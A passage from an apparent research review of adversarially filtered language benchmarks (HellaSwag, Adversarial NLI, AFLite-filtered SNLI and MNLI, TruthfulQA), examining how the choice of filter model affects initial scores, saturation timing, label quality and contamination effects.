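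HellaSwag presents the 63% as reassuring, since a model three times the size of the filter had not come close to solving the test. But a single step up in size, within one family of models trained on the same text, added 22 points, which suggests that this much of the difficulty came from the match between the filter and the model being tested. The experiment did not cover a model that differed from its filter in training as well as in size.

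In the other attempt, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated from the scores of existing models. They plotted each score against the computing time the model had needed for pretraining, converted to hours on one fast graphics card of 2019, and fitted a line in which each tenfold increase in computing time adds the same number of points. The line reached human level at 10⁹ GPU-hours, or more than 100,000 years on a single card. They noted that this assumed no improvement in algorithms or hardware.

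Two months later RoBERTa, a retrained relative of BERT, scored 85.2%, closing 38 of the 48 points between BERT-Large and people. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, pretraining the large version of RoBERTa took roughly 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. That is 120,000 GPU-hours at ten trillion operations a second, which is near the most such a card can do in ordinary precision, or 360,000 at a third of that speed. If BERT-Large's pretraining took around 10,000 GPU-hours, a straight line from there to human level at 10⁹ hours, with hours on a logarithmic scale, would pass 85% at around 80 million hours. That is hundreds of times more than RoBERTa used.

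Part of the error came from better algorithms and data, which the forecast explicitly left out. Another part probably came from the shape of the score curve. Every model used to draw the line scored below 48%, and most scored barely above guessing, on the flat early stretch of the curve. In the worked example, a straight line through the scores one year before release and at release would have put 90% more than five years away, when it was actually 2.6 years away. For this reason, forecasts from the first scores on a filtered benchmark will tend to predict progress that is too slow, even when the pace of research doesn't change.

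### HellaSwag's actual course

The leaderboard kept by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) gives dated scores on the hidden test set.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT-Large (the filter model) | 47.3% |
| July 2019 | Grover-Mega (University of Washington) | 75.4% |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa (Facebook) | 85.2% |
| March 2020 | ALUM (Microsoft) | 85.6% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 95.3% |
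| | People | 95.6% |

HellaSwag lasted two months by the 80% rule, the same as SWAG, but almost four years if saturation means matching human performance. It can therefore serve as an example of either fast or slow saturation.

The climb was also uneven. The top score rose 38 points in the first two months, 0.4 points over the next three and a half years, and then almost ten points in one step. The leaderboard may have missed some results, because most researchers used the public validation questions and never submitted to the hidden test. Still, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also lists 85.6% as the best earlier result. The large gains came with new pretrained models. If the benchmark's publication had prompted sustained work on common sense, scores would probably have risen more steadily.

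The other models in the table were fine-tuned on HellaSwag's training questions, while GPT-4 was given ten solved examples in its prompt, followed by the new question with all four endings together. OpenAI did not disclose how much computing it used to train GPT-4. It was certainly far more than RoBERTa's training took, so the forecast of 10⁹ GPU-hours for human level may have been much less wrong than the forecast for the first 38 points.

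The leaderboard closed in November 2024, but researchers still use HellaSwag on small models. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) used it to compare six ways of training models with 60 million parameters. The models scored between 26.9% and 28.0%, each with a standard error of about 0.45 points. HellaSwag is too easy to separate the best models, and so hard for models this small that the differences between training methods are barely larger than the noise.

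### General progress or help from the benchmark

The case against a large release effect rests on what else BERT and RoBERTa could do. The GLUE language tests make a rough control for SWAG, because *BERT* reports results on both. (The ELMo-based systems in the first column are not identical, but they come from the same generation.)

| | ELMo-based system | GPT | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 71.0 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
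| SWAG | 59.2 | 78.0 | 86.3 |

From GPT to BERT-Large, scores rose by similar amounts, 7.0 points on GLUE and 8.3 on SWAG. From the ELMo generation to GPT, they rose 4.1 points on GLUE and 18.8 on SWAG. So the unusually steep part of SWAG's rise involved no model released after SWAG. Points on the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, and some of GLUE's tests had little room left for improvement. But difficulty selection predicts this pattern, because it produces wrong answers that are just good enough to fool one generation of models and are easy for the next.

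RoBERTa was likewise a general advance. The paper *RoBERTa* describes longer training on more data, and the resulting model matched or beat the best results on GLUE and two reading-comprehension tests. A company would have had reason to try this in 2019 even if HellaSwag had not existed.

However, both benchmarks came with tens of thousands of training questions, which could have raised scores in a way that no earlier dataset would have. Testing a model without fine-tuning is one way to separate the two influences. Tamborrino, Pellicanò and colleagues (2020) did this with RoBERTa in *Pre-training Is (Almost) All You Need*. They hid the words of each ending one at a time, measured how confidently RoBERTa predicted each hidden word, and chose the ending with the highest average confidence. RoBERTa scored 72.5% on SWAG and 58.8% on HellaSwag.

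RoBERTa with no HellaSwag training therefore beat BERT-Large with the full training set by more than 11 points. That gain must come from pretraining, or from the filter having targeted BERT's mistakes and not RoBERTa's. Fine-tuning then raised RoBERTa's score by another 26 points, from 58.8% to 85.2%, though part of that gap may be due to the simple scoring method. The training questions thus mattered a lot for how high RoBERTa scored, but much less for the rise in scores between May and July 2019, because BERT-Large had trained on them too.

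The zero-shot scores also overstate common sense. When Tamborrino and colleagues removed the context, RoBERTa still scored 60.6% on SWAG and 50.8% on HellaSwag, where the context added only eight points. They attributed this to RoBERTa's pretraining on text by people, which led it to prefer human-written endings. A better language model scores higher on these benchmarks partly because it is better at recognising machine writing, which requires neither fine-tuning nor better common sense.

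Larger models further reduced the need for fine-tuning. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 78.9% with no examples and 79.3% with some in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* compares this with 75.4% for a fine-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters, which matches Grover-Mega's score on the leaderboard. Large-scale general pretraining had replaced most of what HellaSwag's training questions supplied, though a fine-tuned ALUM still scored six points higher.

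The most direct evidence that the training questions help comes from *Gemini* (2023), which reports that Google gave its finished models a hundred extra training steps on web extracts matching HellaSwag's training set. Gemini Ultra then scored 96.0% on the validation questions, above the human figure, compared with Google's official result of 87.8% without the extra steps. The two scores are not quite comparable, since Ultra's prompt included one solved example in the first case and ten in the second. But a hundred steps is a tiny amount of training, and the eight-point gap is almost as large as the one between the best model of 2020 and GPT-4. *Gemini* concludes that HellaSwag scores are sensitive to what is in the pretraining data.

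Publishing HellaSwag could count as a release effect because it gave developers a way to raise HellaSwag scores, but the gains from these training questions seem mostly limited to similar questions. BERT-Large scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, 12 points less than after training on HellaSwag itself. On the WikiHow questions, a kind of text that SWAG lacks, it scored 28%, just above guessing. Training on HellaSwag carried over better, with BERT scoring 69% on SWAG's film captions, but its score on SWAG as a whole was still about 15 points lower than after training on SWAG. The training data for Adversarial NLI had a similarly narrow effect.

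HellaSwag may also have gradually made models better in general, because developers have used it for years to choose training data and settings. This slower effect is harder to rule out. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, call HellaSwag's impact on language model development "immeasurable". Nobody has measured that impact, which would require comparing models tuned with HellaSwag against similar models tuned without it.

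### Item quality and the ceiling

Chizhov and colleagues also carried out the most complete audit of HellaSwag. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 validation questions for a list of defects, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of two sets of human annotators. The model agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They also cite a 2023 check by Edwin Chen, which found errors in 36% of 300 sampled questions.

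| Defect | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong options that are utterly implausible in themselves | 85.1% |
| Spelling or grammar errors in the wrong options | 68.6% |
| Spelling or grammar errors in the question text | 30.9% |
| Spelling or grammar errors in the correct option | 24.1% |
| More than one correct option | 8.0% |
| A different option is better than the official answer | 1.1% |

In one wrong option, changing a car seat can improve its colour if you use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". BERT-Large helped select endings like this one as the hardest available. The audit therefore shows that the wrong answers were hard in 2019 because the filter model could not detect what was wrong with them, and that many stop being hard once a model writes fluent English.

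Chizhov and colleagues deleted the question text and kept only the four options. On average, 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored about 92% with the question and 70% without it. All ten models in the comparison answered the same 18% of questions correctly without seeing the question text. Leaked answers do not explain the unchanged answers well, because many of those were wrong.

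The implausible options make the test easier for small models too. The one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored 64% on questions that contain them and 62% overall. Since 85% of the questions contain them, this implies a score of roughly 50% on the rest. Defects in the correct option make the test harder, and Llama scored only 38% where the correct option was incoherent.

Most of these defects do not lower the maximum possible score. A typo in a wrong answer, or a wrong answer that is too silly, does not change which answer is correct, so a perfect model could still score above 64% despite Chen's 36%. A wrong answer key or a second correct option does lower the maximum. A perfect model would lose the 1.1% of questions where the key is wrong. If it had to guess between two equally good options in the 8.0% with several correct answers, it would lose about four more points, for a maximum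 score near 95%.

The human score of 95.6% and GPT-4's 95.3% are both at that level. The human score, based on 400 questions, has a margin of error of about two points, so there is no real difference between them. A model could still score higher by learning which of two acceptable endings tends to be marked correct. Training on text like HellaSwag's own would teach it this, which may partly explain why Gemini Ultra reached 96.0%.

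## Adversarial NLI: questions written to defeat a particular model

Models solved SWAG partly by learning to recognise machine-written text. Adversarial NLI, which came out in October 2019, instead had people write the items meant to fool the model. It also tested filter models, rival models and retrained models on the same items, so its results show roughly how much each of several causes contributes to an early rise in scores.

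### The task and the collection loop

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a short text and a statement and decides whether the text entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Guessing among the three answers scores 33%. In one item, the text is a news report about a biker who hit a lamppost, and the statement is that the lamppost was stationary. The right answer is entailment, because lampposts don't normally move, but the filter model answered that the text left the statement open.

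Nie and colleagues recruited writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each writer received a text and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a statement that fit the label, given the text. A model then classified the statement, and the writer saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model predicted the target label, the writer tried again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. Writers earned a bonus for each statement that fooled the model and other people confirmed.

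Two other people then labelled each statement that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. The test set and the development set, which is held out for tuning, contain only errors that these verifiers confirmed. Statements that the model had classified correctly went into the training data without verification.

There were three rounds, each with a stronger filter model.

- The round 1 model was BERT-Large, trained on two older NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. The texts came from Wikipedia.
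- For round 2, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa and added the round 1 training data and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The texts again came from Wikipedia.
- For round 3, they added the round 2 data to RoBERTa's training and took texts from news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides as well.

In rounds 2 and 3, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each attempt. This kept writers from exploiting the quirks of a single copy.

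### A score of zero and an error rate of 30%

The round 1 BERT model scores 0.0% on that round's 1,000-item test. But its answer differed from the writer's on only 29.7% of the statements people wrote to fool it, and verifiers confirmed only 18.3% of all the statements as model errors.

The model scored zero because the test items all came from statements it had already gotten wrong. Writers produced about 19,000 statements in round 1, of which roughly 3,500 were verified model errors. A much better model that erred on 6% of the statements would still have made enough errors to fill a 1,000-item test, and would also have scored zero on it.

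The error rate depends on how skilled, persistent and well paid the writers were, so it doesn't measure BERT's ability at the task either. The writers also stopped working on a text as soon as the model failed, so the texts on which it was hardest to fool contributed the most statements. Nobody checked the statements on which the model and writer agreed, so both may have been wrong about some. The same model scores 91.3% on SNLI and 86.7% on MNLI, whose writers weren't trying to fool it.

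BERT's error rate in round 1 was 29.7% as recorded but 18.3% when only verified errors were counted, so verifiers did not confirm 38% of its recorded errors. They did not confirm about half of RoBERTa's in rounds 2 and 3. In these cases the human label was wrong or at least disputed. This is a general risk of selecting questions by a model's failures, because the fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that come from bad labels.

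Verification seems to have removed most of the bad labels. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguist check all 3,200 development items, and only 2% to 3% were flagged as flawed. A few more labels have since become outdated. According to one statement, *Toolbox Murders*, the title of a 1978 film and its 2004 remake, is both 41 and 15 years old, which was true only in 2019. The highest achievable score is therefore a little below 100%, but far above any score in the table below.

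### Rebound, a rival's advantage and learning

The table shows accuracy on each round's test set and on MNLI. "Older data" means SNLI and MNLI, plus FEVER in the rows for the second and third filter models.

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, older data (round 1 filter) | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 86.3% |
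| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| BERT, plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 85.6% |
| RoBERTa, older data | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa, plus round 1 (round 2 filter) | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 and 2 (round 3 filter) | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |

When both models are trained on the same older data, RoBERTa scores 47.6% on round 1 and BERT scores 0, but RoBERTa leads by only 4 points on MNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, where relatives of RoBERTa were the filter models, RoBERTa does worse than BERT. So which model scores higher depends largely on which model's failures were used to build the test. RoBERTa came out in July 2019, three months before the benchmark, so the benchmark's publication cannot explain any of its 47.6%. Part of that score reflects a better model, but random guessing would also have beaten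 BERT by 33 points. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) found signs of the same bias with a wider range of models. Adversarial NLI was harder than ordinary tests for all of them, but it lowered the filter model's score disproportionately.

The *rebound* from zero occurs here when someone retrains the model, because each copy starts from different random numbers and makes slightly different mistakes. If the same model retakes the test, it scores zero again, because a trained BERT classifier always gives the same answer to the same item. The filter copies of RoBERTa score 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds because the test contains items that fooled one copy and not another. A freshly trained copy would probably score slightly higher, because none of the items were chosen for fooling it.

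This complicates the most striking result in the table, BERT's rise from 0.0% to 44.2% on round 1 after training on the round 1 data. Nie and colleagues don't report results for a BERT retrained without those data. If such a model behaved like the copies of RoBERTa, about 20 of the 44 points would have come from retraining alone and about 24 from learning.

Rounds 2 and 3 give a cleaner estimate for BERT, because their questions were not written to defeat it. Adding the round 2 data to its training raised its round 2 score by 12.6 points, and adding the round 3 data raised its round 3 score by 12.7 points. Training on released data therefore raises scores substantially, so publishing a benchmark can speed up progress on it.

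It is less clear how much of this was learning to draw inferences. Nie and colleagues also trained a version of RoBERTa that saw only the statements, not the texts. After training on all the data, it scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, while the normal version scored 48.9% and 44.4%. Reading the texts added only about two points. A statement-only model trained on the older data did no better than guessing, so RoBERTa had apparently learned from the new data how writers tend to word statements for each label. Nie and colleagues offer another explanation, that the items were too hard for models to make use of the texts. They point out that RoBERTa scored about 86% on MNLI after training only on Adversarial NLI, so it must have learned a good deal about inference too.

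The best evidence of a broader benefit comes from a separate set of "stress tests", each aimed at one known weakness of NLI models. Adding the Adversarial NLI data to RoBERTa's training raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. The model also gained four or five points on antonyms, while its scores on the other four tests changed by less than one point. The large gain on numerical reasoning is plausible, since Williams and colleagues found that about 40% of the items in rounds 1 and 2 depended on numbers. This comparison uses versions of one model trained with and without the released data, on a test that nobody had filtered against that model. It supports a release effect on a specific skill, though only for developers who trained on the data.

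### Scores since 2019

Later results are scattered, and most cover only one round. The table gives the clearest results. "Prompted" means the model had a few solved examples in its prompt and no special training for the task.

| Date | Model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | RoBERTa | Fine-tuned | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| October 2019 | XLNet | Fine-tuned | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
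| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Prompted | 36.8% | 34.0% | 40.2% |
| January 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Prompted | | 39.6% | |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | Fine-tuned | | | 74.7% |
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Prompted | | | under 70% |
| November 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | | | 66.8 (F1) |

GPT-3's score on round 2 was indistinguishable from guessing, although it scored 79.3% on HellaSwag. It did best on round 3, the hardest round for fine-tuned models. The best earlier results listed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* are the same scores that RoBERTa and XLNet had achieved when the benchmark came out.

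Prompted models improved slowly at first. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a gain of less than six points over GPT-3 on round 2, from a model with three times as many parameters. Fine-tuning produced a much larger gain. *ST-MoE* (2022) reports 74.7% on round 3 for a model with 269 billion parameters, compared with a previous best of 53.4%. As with HellaSwag, most of the gain came in one step with a new large model.

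By 2024 ordinary prompting had caught up with much of this. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 58.1% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, without separating the rounds. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six models from Meta and Mistral on round 3. None exceeded 70%, though the best reached 80% to 90% on some other NLI tests. They also searched the training data of two models they had trained themselves for test items and found no convincing sign that leaks had raised scores.

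The most recent results come from *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), which varied the length and number of solved examples in the prompt. The best of its six open models, all with 30 billion parameters or fewer, reached an F1 score of 66.8 on round 3. F1 balances missed answers against false ones for each label, so it is not quite the same as accuracy. Developers of the strongest models seem to have stopped reporting Adversarial NLI results, and those models may well score above 80%.

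### Why it outlasted SWAG

The top score on SWAG reached 80% within two months of publication, while the top score on round 3 of Adversarial NLI was still 74.7% after 28 months. Selecting items that a model gets wrong therefore guarantees that model a low score, but other models may not solve the benchmark soon.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were made difficult. SWAG's wrong endings shared the style of the model that generated them, but the people writing for Adversarial NLI could use arithmetic, wordplay, outside knowledge or an unusual phrase, and no single discovery would make all of those easy for a model.

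The age of the filter model also matters. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, RoBERTa reached 73.8% on round 1, which used BERT as the filter. On rounds 2 and 3, which used RoBERTa as the filter, no model in that paper got much above 50%. If Nie and colleagues had stopped after round 1, Adversarial NLI would have looked like another benchmark that went from zero to nearly solved very quickly. However, an up-to-date filter doesn't guarantee slow progress, since HellaSwag had one and scores on it still reached 80% in two months.

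The benchmark may have lasted so long partly because few models were tested on it. Madaan and colleagues write that NLI tests have largely disappeared from the evaluation of large language models, and that the only major release with NLI results was GPT-3. That is an exaggeration, since the Megatron-Turing and Phi-3 reports also include them, but such results are sparse. Llama 3.1 405B scored under 70% without any fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned model had done better two years earlier. Fine-tuning the best model of 2024 might have saturated the benchmark that year.

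### New rounds and a moving target

Nie and colleagues expected models to catch up eventually, so they proposed to keep collecting data, using each round to train a stronger model for the next group of writers to attack. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this process into a public website covering four tasks (NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech). It began a fourth NLI round with two model architectures as filters, so that the items would depend less on one model's weaknesses.

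Adding new rounds keeps a test hard but makes progress difficult to track. The three filter models scored 0.0%, 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds, so the current filter model's score on the newest round would stay near 20% however fast models improved. But on the fixed round 1 test, the same three models scored 0.0%, 68.7% and 71.2%.

Nie and colleagues suggest tracking how often writers fool the model. The share of statements that produced verified errors fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2, and to 6.9% on the Wikipedia texts in round 3. They note that this rate measures model quality only if the writers and texts stay equally good at exposing errors. But they raised the writers' pay as the rounds went on and doubled the number of tries after round 1. The extra tries went to texts on which five attempts had already failed, which probably lowered the error rate even without any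 improvement in the model.

Dynabench shows how unstable this measure can be. It reports a verified error rate of 33.2% for NLI, almost four times the rate in round 3. That figure must describe the fourth round alone, because the first three rounds produced all but about 1,000 of the 170,294 examples and had a combined rate of 9.5%. The rise probably came from new writers who were better at fooling the models, or from new texts and a new website that made fooling them easier, since NLI models had surely not become four times worse by 2021.

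The test's content can also change between rounds. Williams and colleagues found that the share of items that depend on numbers fell from 40.8% in round 1 to 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. They expected a fall like this, because a model trained on earlier rounds should get better at numbers, which would lead writers to try other tricks. But nearly all the fall came in round 3, when the source texts also changed. Numbers appear in 73% of the round 2 texts but only 42% of the round 3 texts, so the new sources may explain more of the fall than the retraining.

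Kiela and colleagues say that the difficulty of comparing results over time is probably the main obstacle to researchers adopting a changing benchmark. They recommend testing each model on every round, along with good fixed tests. Their hate speech project did this, and after four rounds of collection and retraining, its final model scored 94% on HateCheck, an outside test not used in the collection. Running old and new models on the same fixed items also allows a direct comparison of their abilities, which the newest round alone cannot provide.

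Collecting new rounds is also expensive. An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and Kiela and colleagues expected the price to rise as models became harder to fool. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a later expansion of the site that let outside researchers set up their own tasks. Users can also upload models, which the site scores on all of a task's datasets and can add to the models that writers try to fool. For NLI, however, the fourth round did not replace the earlier ones. Madaan and colleagues in 2024 and Perez and colleagues in 2026 both used round 3, now a fixed benchmark of statements that fooled RoBERTa in 2019.

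## Filtered and unfiltered questions from the same source

Most of the comparisons so far involve tests that differ in more than the filter. Phang and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment. They filtered each of four existing language tests with 18 models in turn, and gave every version to the same 18 models. SNLI and MNLI test inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. None of the original tests had used a model to select its items.

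### How AFLite removes easy items

The filter was AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"), which first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a paper about a set of common-sense puzzles. Unlike SWAG's filter, AFLite only deletes items, so it works on any labelled dataset, and it doesn't retrain a large model in every round. Phang and colleagues used a version with five steps.

1. They fine-tune the filter model on a small part of the training data (10% for SNLI and MNLI). They then use it to convert each item into a representation, a list of numbers summarising what the model picks up from the text.
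2. They train 64 simple classifiers to predict the right answer from those numbers alone. Each classifier trains on a different random subset of the training items.
3. Each classifier predicts the answers to items it did not train on. An item's predictability is the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. They delete the items with a predictability of 75% or more.
5. They train new classifiers on the remaining training items and repeat, until a round finds few predictable items.

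Repeating the filtering matters because the first classifiers rely on the most common clues. Once the items with those clues are removed, later classifiers must use subtler ones. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested a version with only one model and one round. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the SNLI items this version selected, and 62.6% on the same number of items selected by the full procedure.

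AFLite normally filters a whole dataset before it is split into training and test items. Phang and colleagues changed this so that the test items never influenced the classifiers. They also trained the 18 competing models separately, on complete training sets. Versions of a test differed only in which test items remained.

### One test, eighteen filters

On the full MNLI set, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81% and 91%. The large version of DeBERTa v3 scored highest, at 90.8%. When Phang and colleagues used that model as the filter, no model scored above 45% on the remaining questions, where guessing would score about 33%. Each of the 16 models therefore lost at least 36 points.

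DeBERTa got 9.2% of the full test set wrong and at least 55% of the filtered set, so the filtered set can contain at most about a sixth of the original items. Most of the deletions happened in the first round of filtering.

If someone had published the remaining items as a new benchmark, its best initial score would have been under 45%. The same models scored up to 91% on the pool that the items came from, so the choice of filter alone lowered the starting score by more than 45 points. These scores come from freshly trained models, including a fresh copy of the filter model, so they are not artificial like the zero in Adversarial NLI's first round.

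Stronger filters generally produced harder tests on all four datasets. The weakest models, however, did slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models depend on simple rules of thumb. If so, a weak filter would keep the items that break those rules, while a strong filter would delete the ones it can solve.

The drop was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance even after the strongest filtering. Phang and colleagues suspect that these tests were harder for models to begin with, so the simple classifiers were worse at picking out the easy items. Filtering may therefore lower scores most on old tests that models have nearly solved.

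Filtering also changed the models' rankings. On full MNLI their scores span 31 points, but after the strongest filtering most fall between 35% and 45%, close enough to guessing that a few lucky answers can move a model several places. However, when the filter and the competitor started from the same pretrained model, the competitor nearly always dropped several places and never rose. HellaSwag's experiment with weaker filters was consistent with this pattern.

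### A steeper rise from the same three models

Phang and colleagues tested all their models at one time, so their results explain why first scores were low but not how soon later models would have solved the filtered tests. Their models were also fairly small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and did not include GPT-3 or any similar model.

An experiment by Le Bras and colleagues partly fills the gap, because it tested newer models on data filtered with older ones. They filtered SNLI with ESIM (using GloVe, an older set of word representations), with BERT and with RoBERTa, then scored three systems released between early 2018 and July 2019.

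| Version of SNLI | ESIM with ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | Rise from first to last | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 3.9 points | 88.1% |
| Filtered with ESIM | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 17.4 points | 82.3% |
| Filtered with BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 17.2 points | 80.3% |
| Filtered with RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 10.7 points | 77.8% |

The three systems improved by 3.9 points on the unfiltered test and by 17.4 points on the version filtered using the oldest model. Someone who saw only the filtered results would conclude that progress on inference had been more than four times as fast. None of these filtered tests existed while researchers were building the three systems, so publishing them cannot have caused the difference.

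The filter also affects when the largest gain occurs. Most of the gain on the ESIM-filtered version comes with BERT, while the larger gain on the BERT-filtered version comes with RoBERTa. RoBERTa's lead over BERT grows from 1.3 points on the ESIM-filtered version to 9.6 on the BERT-filtered one. This matches the bend in the worked example.

Two things complicate this contrast. First, the unfiltered scores were already above the human figure, so they had little room to rise. The odds of a correct answer improved about 1.6-fold on the unfiltered version and 2.3-fold on the ESIM-filtered one, which is a real difference but a smaller one than in the raw scores. Second, Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training data as well as the test, leaving 92,000 to 138,000 of the 550,000 training items. The smaller amount of data had little effect by itself, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained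 on 92,000 items picked at random.

### Items on which people disagree

A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because its official answer is doubtful, and a filter that selects for model failure can pick up both kinds. SNLI and MNLI make it possible to check for doubtful answers, because five people labelled each test item and the datasets record every vote. An item entered the test only if at least three of them agreed on the label.

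On the full MNLI set, 88.5% of individual votes match the official answer. This agreement falls to 87.2% on the items left after filtering with the weakest model and to 73.2% on those left after filtering with the strongest. SNLI shows nearly the same fall, from 88.1% to 73.2%. Agreement is about 90% on the items AFLite deleted in its first round, whichever model it used.

An average of 73.2% is possible only if at least a third of the surviving items were decided by three votes to two. A model may lose a point on such items for a reasonable reading of the text. Phang and colleagues could not say how many items were really difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Adversarial NLI's verifiers had the same problem, which also arises with the wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam.

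Doubtful answers explain only part of the low scores. The typical annotator matched the official answer 15 points less often on the filtered MNLI items than on the full set, while DeBERTa's score fell by at least 46 points. The annotators' agreement rates are somewhat inflated, because each person's vote helped decide the official answer.

### TruthfulQA's two parts

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) includes both filtered and unfiltered questions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a myth or misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

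TruthfulQA filtered its first set of questions by testing each one on GPT-3 several times and discarding those the model consistently got right, which left 437. It then added 380 questions without testing them on the model. The question writers had just learned which kinds of questions GPT-3 gets wrong, so this second set is not truly unfiltered, and the comparison probably understates how much easier a fresh set of questions would have been.

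The table gives the average truth score, based on people's ratings of each answer. Lin and colleagues report scores for the unfiltered questions and for all the questions, and the filtered scores are calculated from those.

| Model | Filtered part | Unfiltered part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (the filter model) | 14.4% | 28.4% | 14.0 points |
| The same model with a "helpful" prompt | 57.8% | 59.5% | 1.7 points |
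| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 21.7% | 25.8% | 4.1 points |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 30.3% | 31.6% | 1.3 points |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 28.8% | 37.8% | 9.0 points |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 23.8% | 28.7% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 29.8% | 0.9 points |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 39.6% | 37.5% | −2.1 points |

The filter model has by far the largest gap. The other models' gaps range from −2 to 9 points, and because the parts are so small, gaps of up to about six points could be due to chance. The filter model scored above zero on the filtered part because Lin and colleagues removed only the questions it consistently got right, leaving those it sometimes got right.

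The "helpful" prompt told the same model to answer literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Its score rose by 43 points on the filtered part and by 31 on the unfiltered part, without any new training. Most of this rise came from declining to answer, which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

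Filtering also affected one of the benchmark's best-known findings, that larger models are less truthful. From the second-largest GPT-3 model to the largest, the score falls by 7 points on the filtered questions and rises by about 3 on the unfiltered ones. The largest model was used as the filter, which may partly explain why it scored lowest in the family. The broader trend doesn't depend on the filter, since the two largest models also did worse than the smallest on the unfiltered questions. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in the GPT-Neo/J family, which they had not used as a filter.

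Few later results are reported separately for the filtered and unfiltered parts. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) gives them for three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on a multiple-choice version of the test. When the researchers took the answer the model gave the highest probability, the scores on the filtered and unfiltered parts were 31% and 38% for the smallest model, 43% and 44% for the middle one, and 33% and 43% for the largest. So questions chosen to fool GPT-3 also seem to have been somewhat harder for another company's models two years later. But the gap depends on the scoring, because when the researchers instead took the answer whose probability rose most once the model had seen the question, the largest model scored 59% on the filtered part and 56% on the unfiltered part.

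Other evidence points to progress that filtering cannot explain. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's preferences. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, and the improvement was equally strong on questions that had not been selected for being hard for GPT-3.

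Usable figures are missing for stronger models. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 81.0% and Claude Opus 78.2% on the whole multiple-choice test, but it shows separate results for the filtered and unfiltered questions only in a chart. No separate scores seem to exist for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. It is also no longer possible to rerun the filter model for a fresh baseline. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues wanted to do this for *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) but found that the version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues used was no longer available.

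Haimes and colleagues also found that the unfiltered part had become a poor baseline for newer models. They wrote new questions to match the ones about misconceptions in that part, and checked that neither people nor a trained classifier could reliably tell the two sets apart. Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets. Some newer models scored up to 16 points higher on the published questions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points higher. The most likely reason is that the published questions had entered training data or influenced development in some other way, which inflated the newer models' scores on them.

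### Whether filtering makes a better test

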